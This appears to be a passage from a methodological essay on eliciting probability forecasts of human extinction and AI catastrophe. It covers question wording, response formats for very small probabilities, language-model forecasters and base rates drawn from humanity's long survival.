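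Asking for the probability of an event by a given year can produce different forecasts from asking for the year by which the event reaches a given probability. AI Impacts used both kinds of question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Some respondents gave probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead, and others gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the choice affected the answers to all their prediction questions. Their regression implies that people who named dates expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers to arrive roughly 30% sooner than people who gave probabilities did. That estimate is imprecise and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

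The gap was wider in 2023. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance of such machines within 34 years, while those who gave dates for fixed probabilities implied 17 years. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the chance within a decade would be 18% on the first figure and 33% on the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which kind of question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. This is a sensible default, but it makes the published date depend partly on how the designers chose to combine the two kinds of question.

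Fixed-probability questions have an extra problem when they ask about extinction, because somebody who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive can't name a year by which the chance of extinction reaches 50%. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's AI skeptics similarly answered "never" when asked for the year in which AI would displace humans. A researcher could ask about a 1% chance instead, but some people won't expect the chance to reach even that. It is safer to ask for the probability of extinction by a fixed year. Asking about several years also lets the researcher check that a forecaster's probability never falls as the deadline gets later.

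A deadline can also have little effect on the answers. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the AI Impacts question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Perhaps AI researchers expect nearly all of the danger within a century. They may also have assumed roughly that period when they answered the question without a deadline, or paid little attention to the added phrase.

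Members of the public give higher probabilities of extinction for longer periods, but their answers imply an odd pattern of yearly risk. In July 2018, 395 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, estimated the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. The medians were 1%, 5% and 20%. Taken as one person's forecast, these figures imply that the yearly risk is about four times as high in the second half-century as in the first, then about half that for the next four centuries. It seems more likely that people picked round numbers that felt suitably small, medium and large. Each person also answered for all three periods, which may have led them to space their answers out.

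### Words and earlier questions

The same survey tested whether the verb matters. Some participants estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that they would "be wiped out". The answers did not differ significantly, although the second phrase might suggest a sudden and violent end and exclude a slow decline in births.

This is mildly reassuring for anyone comparing surveys that use different verbs. However, answers to the 100-year question varied widely, with a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If about half the participants saw each phrase, the survey could easily have missed a four-point difference between the means.

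Some differences between questions that look just as minor have gone along with gaps of decades between the answers. In its surveys, AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2047, but for all occupations only by 2116. One would expect the two dates to be close, or the one for occupations to be earlier, because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Portfolio reports a similar gap in the edition published in 2026, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

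Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, and they point out that the questions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Respondents who gave a date for tasks skipped that exercise but read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the explanation, a researcher who repeats a question from an earlier survey should also repeat the questions and instructions that came before it, because changing them could change the answers even if opinions stayed the same.

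### Telling people what to assume

Forecasts of a catastrophe depend on what people expect others to do about it. A respondent may think that unrestricted AI would be deadly but give a low probability because she expects governments to restrict it. If X is the catastrophe and U means that developers proceed without restrictions, her overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | U) P(U) + P(X | not U) P(not U)

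where P(X | U) is the probability of X if U is true. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of catastrophe without restrictions, 5% with them, and a 60% chance that there will be none. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. If the question tells her to assume no restrictions, her answer should be 20%.

Someone who wants to know how much danger humanity faces needs the 14%, but a government deciding whether to impose restrictions needs the 20% and the 5%, because the 14% already includes a guess about what governments will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, for example, some participants lowered their forecasts because political and public concern about AI was growing.

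*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey whose question included such an assumption. The question used AI Impacts' general wording and added: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." The respondents were audience members at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

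Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023, without the added sentence, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kestin and Soares list several possible explanations for the difference besides the added assumption: the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey, and the respondents picked from ranges instead of typing in a number. Nobody in the audience answered without the assumption, so the survey cannot show how much it contributed. Omitting the sentence for a random half of the audience would have allowed its effect to be measured.

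After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. The added sentence cannot explain that rise because it appeared both times, but some people may have felt social pressure to agree with the speaker.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a scenario with a very different assumption. In this scenario, called "Pragmatic Mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to deal with the risks. Comparing a figure from it directly with one from the Harvard survey would be a mistake, because the two forecasts assume different conditions. Giving the scenario a name at least makes that mistake easier to notice.

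It is better to ask for forecasts both with and without the assumption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, when the question set no condition, the median forecaster expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay roughly the same. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that two more large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The effect of the condition is hard to judge from these answers because one is an expected number of countries and the other is a probability. The comparison works best when forecasters estimate the same quantity in both versions.

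### Listing causes and dividing up the answers

A survey designer may want to help respondents by listing ways in which humanity could die out. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory of why such a list can raise the answer. They suggested that people judge a description by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which they called its support, and compare this with the support for the alternative:

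P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for description A. Breaking a general description into parts, which is called unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the support rises even though the event is the same. For example, people tend to judge "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" more likely than "death from natural causes".

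The effect can be larger if people judge each part separately and the researcher adds up the answers. A respondent who gives 2% for extinction from any cause might give 1% each to AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and everything else, because 1% seems modest for each. Those answers add up to 4%.

Asking about causes separately does not always produce a higher total. The XPT superforecasters' figures for separate causes of extinction added up to much less than their figure for extinction overall. Their list of causes was incomplete, and they had spent months on the topic, so the result does not refute the theory. But it does mean that nobody can correct for unpacking by dividing every total by a standard factor.

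Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related effect in 2005, which they called partition dependence. When people divide probability among the categories on a form, they seem to start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. A simple model of this is

answer = λ/n + (1 − λ)q

where n is the number of categories, q is the probability that the person would give without any influence from the form, and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Take an invented respondent with q = 2% for extinction and λ = 0.1. If the form offers only extinction and survival, she gives extinction 6.8%. If it splits extinction into four causes and leaves survival as one category, her answers for the four causes add up to 9.8%. If extinction is one of five possible outcomes for humanity, she gives it 3.8%. Her beliefs are the same each time.

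The AI Impacts surveys may show partition dependence in practice. Respondents answered one of the extinction questions and also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad category is broader than extinction, and the question told people to assume that such machines would exist, so answers should be higher than for extinction from AI. But in 2023 the mean was 9%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% for the three extinction wordings. That fits partition dependence, since five categories pull answers towards 20% while a yes-or-no question pulls them towards 50%. The means were much closer in 2022, at 14% for the extremely bad category and 15.7% for the general extinction wording, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. Grace and colleagues emphasise the medians,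 which were 5% or 10% on all four questions, and consider the answers mostly consistent.

This effect may also have influenced the Harvard survey. Of its seven answer ranges, only one was below 5% and four began at 40% or higher. People who picked a range at random would choose 40% or higher 57% of the time, and the midpoints of the seven ranges average 50%. Before the talk, 57% of the audience chose 40% or higher, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

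After the talk, 61% chose the same range again, whereas random choices would match only about one time in seven, so the audience was not simply picking at random. The layout may still have pulled uncertain people towards the middle of the list. The same audience might well have given a lower figure on a form with several ranges below 5%.

The safest order is to ask for the total probability first, without listing causes. The researcher can then ask about separate causes, including "any other cause", and show respondents the sum so that they can revise whichever figures they trust least.

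### Language models as respondents

Large language models, which some researchers now use for forecasting, can also give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on ordinary questions about politics, markets and similar subjects. They used pairs of questions with the same meaning, questions with their opposites, and sets in which one event included another. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the answers contradicted each other in more than half the cases for almost every model and type of test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

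The models contradicted themselves much less often when they answered all the related questions in one chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases, and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of thirty. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation as a contradiction, however small, so their percentages do not show how serious the errors were. They also did not test questions about extinction.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models about extinction using AI Impacts' general wording. The median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk used only one wording, so this agreement between models does not show that any of them would answer consistently if the wording changed. The prompt also described four ways AI could cause the catastrophe, unlike the question for human researchers, and this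 unpacking may have raised the models' answers.

Human respondents might also be more consistent if they saw the related questions together, but they could then adjust their answers to match, which would hide the effect of the wording. Measuring that effect requires a separate group for each version. Researchers who want a coherent forecast should instead give all the versions to the same people.

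### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a survey designer wants to know about extinction and starts with the question "How likely is it that AI will wipe us out?" Four changes would make it much harder to misread.

1. State the event: "How likely is it that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000?" This uses the XPT's threshold. It removes the readings in which "wipe us out" includes the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of power to machines.

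2. State what counts as the cause: "How likely is it that the human population will fall below 5,000 because of events that would not have happened without AI, whether AI systems acted on their own or people used them?" Respondents no longer have to guess whether a war or an engineered pathogen counts if AI played an essential part. The new wording also doesn't steer them towards a loss of control, as the AI Impacts control wording may have done.

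3. Add a deadline: "by the end of 2100". Without it, one person might have the next twenty years in mind and another the next thousand. The designer can ask the same question about 2050 to check that the earlier date never gets the higher probability.

4. State the assumption: "Allow for any laws and safety measures that you expect governments and companies to adopt." This stops some respondents from imagining that companies proceed unimpeded while others forecast how governments will react.

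The complete question then reads:

> How likely is it that the human population will fall below 5,000 by the end of 2100 because of events that would not have happened without AI, whether AI systems acted on their own or people used them? Allow for any laws and safety measures you expect governments and companies to adopt.

A designer who also wants a figure for loss of control should ask the same people a follow-up question: "How much of that probability comes from cases in which people could not control the AI systems involved?" Respondents are then dividing a number they have already given, so the narrower event cannot get a higher probability than the broader one.

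## Choosing how forecasters give very small probabilities

Besides wording the question, the designer also has to decide how forecasters will give their answers. Forecasters might type a percentage, complete the phrase "1 in X", drag a slider or click on a range. For very small probabilities, this choice can affect the answers far more than the wording does.

### The public survey that switched to odds

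Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

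The institute then went back to people from the same sample with a new form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X so that there was a "1 in X" chance of each catastrophe. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The drops are

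0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

so the first answer was 750,000 times the second for extinction from any cause, and 600,000 times for AI. A chance of 1 in 15 million is slightly worse than that of winning a lottery jackpot by picking six numbers out of 49.

The public's second answer, 1 in 15 million, looks far too low, even though people had more information when they gave it. The XPT's experts and superforecasters agreed on about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for asteroids and other non-human causes alone. The public's second answer is about 600 times lower than that, and it covers *all* causes together. The first answer, 5%, may well be too high.

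The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. Respondents rated AI-caused extinction two fifths as likely as extinction from any cause on the first form and half as likely on the second. This rough match suggests that people may compare dangers more consistently than they estimate the probability of each one.

### What the survey can't separate

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The two surveys fill only two of the four possible combinations:

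| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | first survey: 5% | not run |
| **"1 in X"** | not run | follow-up: 1 in 15 million |

The odds format could have caused the whole drop, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages for elections and weather. Or the examples could have caused it, by reminding people that probabilities can be far below 1%. The two might also have reinforced each other. People may also have taken the second request for the same forecast as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

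To separate the effects of the format and the examples, a researcher would randomly assign new respondents to the four combinations and ask each person only once. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the format, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the examples. A fifth group could complete "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die or dying in a car accident. If that group still gave values of X in the millions, rare examples would not be needed to explain the drop.

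There is already some evidence that the examples matter. Karger says that when the institute repeated the exercise without the lowest probabilities on the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left. They may have meant that extinction is as unlikely as anything the institute could name, in which case their figure reflects the list more than the probability of extinction. Karger is also unsure how to interpret these answers.

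He gives a rough example of the opposite problem. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and put the chance at about 15%. Somebody choosing from a list of probabilities that went down to 1 in 10 million would probably not have picked 15% to express optimism.

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how far their answers would move. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement of the XPT results, expected them to move less, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the public. This is plausible, and the superforecasters did give answers as low as 0.004% without a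 list to prompt them. But a shift much smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still matter. If the form lowered the experts' 6% by a factor of ten, it would become 0.6%, which is below the superforecasters' 1%.

### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Answers can also depend on how people enter a percentage. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace and Young (2024) describe four small polls of the American public that they ran for AI Impacts, with about 570 respondents in total. Respondents estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, using a text box, a slider or buttons that showed ranges. Overall, the mean was 24% and the median 11%, but people who saw buttons gave substantially lower answers than the rest. Young suggests that the buttons for "below 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable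 and more socially acceptable.

Everyone then read an argument and answered again. In the main poll, 65% kept the same answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, which Grace and Young attribute to the difficulty of finding the same spot twice. If they are right, a researcher who uses a slider to measure persuasion will mistake some accidental shifts for changes of mind. Grace and Young call the exercise small and scrappy and say that they did not check it carefully for errors, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

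None of the three inputs is well suited to a probability of 0.01%. On a 500-pixel slider that runs from 0 to 100%, each pixel covers 0.2 percentage points, so 0.01% is a twentieth of a pixel from the end. A "below 1%" button records 0.9% and 1 in 15 million as the same answer. Analysts must also convert each button to a number before averaging the results. Grace and Young used roughly the geometric mean of the range, which is about 11% for 5–25%, compared with an ordinary midpoint of 15%. The geometric mean for "below 1%" is zero unless the analyst makes up a lower limit.

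A text box lets forecasters enter any number, including a mistaken one. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, which reports the 2018 survey of Mechanical Turk workers, excluded people who entered percentages above 100. Those errors are easy to see, but if someone means a probability of 0.01, or 1%, and types 0.01 into a percentage box, the analyst will read it as 0.01% and have no way of noticing the mistake.

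Designers sometimes offer a long menu of exact figures instead. One survey on existential risk from AI listed 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. A critic objected that respondents would infer from so many finely spaced low options that low answers are normal. He also noted that the list started with the lowest figures, so he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%, though he doubted that this mattered much.

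The objection that the menu favours low answers is reasonable, but the effect is smaller than it seems. Someone who picked options at random would have a median answer of 20% and an average of 33%, far above what most forecasters give for extinction. No menu is neutral. One with equal steps across the whole range would raise both figures to 50%, and people who believe the probability is 0.01% would have no option that matched their view.

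### Why people both ignore and inflate tiny probabilities

In 1979, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed that people handle very small probabilities erratically. Most of the time people treat them as zero. For example, they rarely think about a falling crane on the way to work. But according to Morris, who describes the institute's research plans, people who are asked to consider such a possibility tend to give it too much weight. This creates what she calls a "Heisenberg effect", in which asking the question changes what the researcher wants to measure.

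Kahneman and Tversky later fitted a curve to the choices people made between gambles. It gives the weight that a probability p carries in a decision:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, so a 1% chance of losing money influenced people about as much as a 4% chance should have. The curve describes choices rather than stated beliefs, and their gambles included no probabilities below 1%, so it would be a mistake to use it to correct a forecast of one in a million. But it does show that people can exaggerate a small risk even when the experimenter tells them its exact probability.

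Near zero, errors in stated probabilities also have much more room to go up than down. Suppose that 99 people say 0.001% and one person misreads the question and says 50%. The mean is then about 0.5%, roughly 500 times the answer almost everyone gave. The median stays at 0.001%, which is a good reason to prefer it for rare events. But the median doesn't correct the error if the form shifts most people's answers in the same direction, as seems to have happened in the public survey.

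People can work with tiny probabilities when they can calculate them. The chance of matching all six lottery numbers is about 1 in 14 million if they are drawn from 49 and 1 in 45 million if they are drawn from 59. No one could feel the difference, but anyone can calculate that the first is about three times as likely. There is no such formula for extinction, so forecasters have to rely much more on judgement.

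### If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%

On ordinary questions, the fine distinctions that good forecasters make contain real information. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters' Brier scores got significantly worse when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%. But rounding tests of this kind divide the scale into equal steps, and even with a hundred steps, 0.001% and 0.000001% fall into the same one.

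A track record can't settle the matter either. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.001% to a large number of unrelated events and none of them happens. Since

(1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 5%

she would need about 300,000 such forecasts before the lack of events became good evidence that 0.001% was too high. The tournaments that identified the superforecasters covered a little over 500 events in four years.

Morris, citing a 2019 paper by the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, says some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters might confuse 0.000001% with 0.001%, society should treat a forecast of the lower figure as though it were the higher one. With eight billion people alive, a 0.001% chance of extinction means 80,000 expected deaths, and a 0.000001% chance means 80. If a government will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, it should spend up to $800 billion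 to remove the first risk but only $800 million to remove the second. A $10 billion precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worth buying at 0.001% but not at 0.000001%.

Replacing the low figure with the high one goes further than the doubt justifies. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.001% and a 90% chance that the forecasters have it right. The probability it should use is

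0.1 × 0.001% + 0.9 × 0.000001% ≈ 0.0001%

This probability is a tenth of what the precautionary rule would use, but it is a hundred times the original forecast and enough to justify the $10 billion. Advocates of precaution are right that doubt about a tiny forecast usually raises the probability one should act on. But the same is true of a tiny forecast that a technology will *prevent* a catastrophe, so a rule that raises only the probabilities of danger will block technologies that would have made people safer.

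Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, thinks people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they ought to say 0.000001% than the reverse, because 0.001% already sounds like the most unlikely thing imaginable. If so, the precautionary rule corrects for a mistake that forecasters seldom make. He may be right about people who answer in percentages, but the follow-up survey suggests that the typical respondent can give too low a probability when using the odds format with a list of rare events.

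The institute planned to test whether people can distinguish between very small probabilities. Morris describes two tests for top forecasters. The first is whether their judgements of very small probabilities contradict each other, and the second is whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Good results would show that some people can make these distinctions in principle, though a simulation with known rules is easier to forecast than the next eighty years.

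### Ways to improve the scale

Pinsent suggests asking people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then to narrow it down, perhaps to 1 in 400. This gives small probabilities as much space as large ones, and respondents don't need to know how common other risks are, such as death by lightning. But the choice of bands can still influence their answers. If the list runs down to 1 in 100 million, a person with no idea will probably choose something near the middle, around 1 in 10,000. The designer can check for this by giving some people a shorter list.

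A form can ask whether extinction is more or less likely than a familiar event whose probability is known. Karger tried this method on Rodriguez during their interview, asking her to estimate the risk of death from bee and wasp stings. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the answer he had in mind, around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, so reference risks don't always lower people's answers. Karger stresses that one success doesn't show that the method works on average.

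The reference risks also have to cover a period comparable to the question's. Mellers and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. Over the 78 years from the XPT to 2100, that adds up to about 1 in 115,000. A form that shows the annual figure beside a question about 2100 makes the earthquake risk look 78 times smaller than it should.

The form can ask for a percentage and, later, for odds. If someone has written 2% in one place and 1 in 30 million in another, the form can point out that 2% is 1 in 50 and ask which answer they want to keep. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving readers a risk in more than one format, and favours frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%. It also warns that people may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Asking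 for "X in 10 million" avoids that confusion, although the large denominator could suggest that the answer ought to be small.

Frequencies aren't always easier than probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a weather experiment in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies, contrary to earlier research. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), experts on oesophageal cancer found it very hard to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. Picturing ten million copies of human civilisation, a few of which die out, is presumably harder. The same experts disliked marking their answers on a bare line from 0 to 1, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them out to look neat.

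*Consistency prompts.* Besides adding up respondents' figures for separate causes, the form can show them what those figures imply about each cause. In Pinsent's example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics would read that they attribute 80% of that risk to natural pandemics, and could then change either figure. This catches careless answers with little effort, but it doesn't test whether the general level is right, because dividing every answer by a thousand would leave them just as consistent. It works better when one of the figures has outside support. A respondent who had given 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause could be shown that the XPT's figure for asteroids alone is higher, and would have to reject that figure or raise their own.

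The institute has reported trying only one of these remedies, reference risks, on questions about extinction. That trial measured how much answers changed but could not show whether they became more accurate. In 2024, Karger described a larger experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, on questions whose answers researchers can check. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers at low probabilities than others. Karger did not say which worked best and cautioned that the differences might not hold up. The institute does not appear to have published the results since.

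The most useful precaution is to split the sample, giving half of the respondents a percentage box and the other half an order-of-magnitude question, and to publish both medians. Medians of 1% and 0.5% would suggest that the choice of format made little difference. If the medians were 5% and 1 in 15 million, neither should be used in a cost-benefit analysis, because the answer would depend too heavily on the format.

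## Giving forecasters a starting point when there is no base rate

Forecasters usually start with the base rate for events like floods or car accidents, meaning how often such events have happened before. Human extinction has never happened, so its base rate is zero, which is not a usable forecast. But humanity has lasted a long time, which limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes can be.

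### What humanity's survival shows

Suppose that natural hazards have had the same chance, μ, of ending humanity in every year so far. The chance of surviving t years is then about e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and the highest yearly risk that would still have given them a 5% chance of lasting that long is

μ = ln(20) / 300,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

This 95% upper limit comes to about 0.1% a century. It isn't a good forecast, because the record would look the same if the true risk were a thousand times lower. A forecaster who started by treating every yearly rate as equally plausible would get an average of about 1 in 300,000 a year. One who started with more weight on low rates would get a lower average.

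Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used a stricter version of this reasoning. They took a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, at which long survival is almost certain, and asked how much worse higher risks explain the record. The answer depends on when the record starts:

| Length of the record | Risk that fits 10 times worse | Risk that fits a million times worse |
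|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, older estimate) | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Counting *Homo erectus* as one of us lowers the limit tenfold, so even this calculation involves a judgement about which past cases are relevant.

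Other evidence fits these limits. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out in a given year, and that a typical species of early human lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Very large volcanic eruptions need not kill everyone, so a recent estimate that they happen once every 17,000 years does not contradict the limits. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

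The XPT's forecasts for asteroids and other non-human causes also look reasonable by this standard. Over the 78 years to 2100, a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year adds up to 0.009%, and both groups gave about 0.004%.

### Why the limit does not cover new technologies

All of this assumes that the risk today is no higher than the risk our ancestors faced. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and putting those 81 years into the first formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% a year, or nearly 98% a century, which rules out almost nothing. The record is even shorter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

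The survival record is still useful when a new technology makes an old hazard worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of someone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. For that to be true, modern conditions such as air travel must have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it was, or 870 times by the tightest limit. A forecaster can argue about a multiplier like that more easily than about a bare probability.

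### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

An obvious objection to using the survival record is that anyone who does the calculation is bound to find that humanity survived, because otherwise nobody would be here to do it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate natural risks. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a thousand planets in this position, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took that frequency as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the event gets deadlier, and Ćirković and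 colleagues say that estimates from the historical record deserve no confidence if the event always kills everybody.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument uses only part of the evidence. The survivors know how many eruptions there were, but they also know that they survived, and long survival is more likely where eruptions are rare.

Suppose people have lived through eleven million-year periods and find traces of one eruption, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two effects favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, so the survivors should believe a figure close to the frequency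 they observed.

The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. A fisherman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones, and sceptics think humanity is in the same position. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who studies the same geological record but is in no danger from eruptions on Earth. She could have found that life on Earth had ended, so she can learn from the fact that it hasn't. A human who knows everything she knows has no reason to reach a different conclusion. Thomas's argument applies ordinary reasoning about chances to cases where the outcome affects how many people ever exist, a step he admits is controversial, but it still seems stronger than the sceptical argument.

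The dispute also has a limited effect in practice. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the objection in several ways, and in the simplest model their limits moved by less than a factor of two. The record would be useless only if a species needed an almost fixed period of around 200,000 years before it could do science. They find this implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Ćirković and colleagues apply their correction only to hazards that scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth; estimates based on counting asteroids through a telescope, for example, avoid the problem.

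### Borrowing a rate from something else

For new dangers, forecasters often borrow a rate from events that seem similar. Statisticians call such a group of events a reference class.

*Near misses.* Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, but there have been several close calls. A forecaster can multiply the number of close calls per year by the chance that one of them turns into war. If there were ten in 80 years (an invented count) and each had a 1% to 10% chance of escalating, the yearly risk would be about 0.1% to 1.3%. The chance of escalation is a guess, because the same crisis could be evidence that safeguards work or that everyone was lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do a similar calculation using President Kennedy's remark that the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk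 of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. But that result depends entirely on Kennedy's impression and the assumed one in a thousand.

*Smaller disasters.* If small disasters are common enough, a forecaster can plot how their frequency falls with size and extend the line to larger ones. This works well for asteroids, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

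Extending the line is much riskier for disasters that people cause. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear. Even a good trend would have to be extended from disasters that kill 10,000 people to one that kills eight billion, which is 800,000 times larger. If the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to its size, it drops by a factor of 800,000. If it is inversely proportional to the size to the power of 1.5, it drops by a further factor of about 900. The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 article on possible causes, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a wide range of environments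 and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

*Other species and civilisations.* Forecasters could start from the average extinction rate of mammals, but humans should be safer than a typical mammal because they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. However, our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, and anyone who expects AI to surpass people might think that comparison is more relevant. Past civilisations are even less helpful because they have never all collapsed at once. When Roman rule collapsed in western Europe, for example, people elsewhere carried on.

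A forecaster can therefore get very different starting points from equally true facts. Every forecast involves choosing which facts to start from, and Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a matter of degree. In their example, an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer uses. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. They argue that extinction from AI is further from any precedent than either of these cases, since no past extinction or industrial revolution shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

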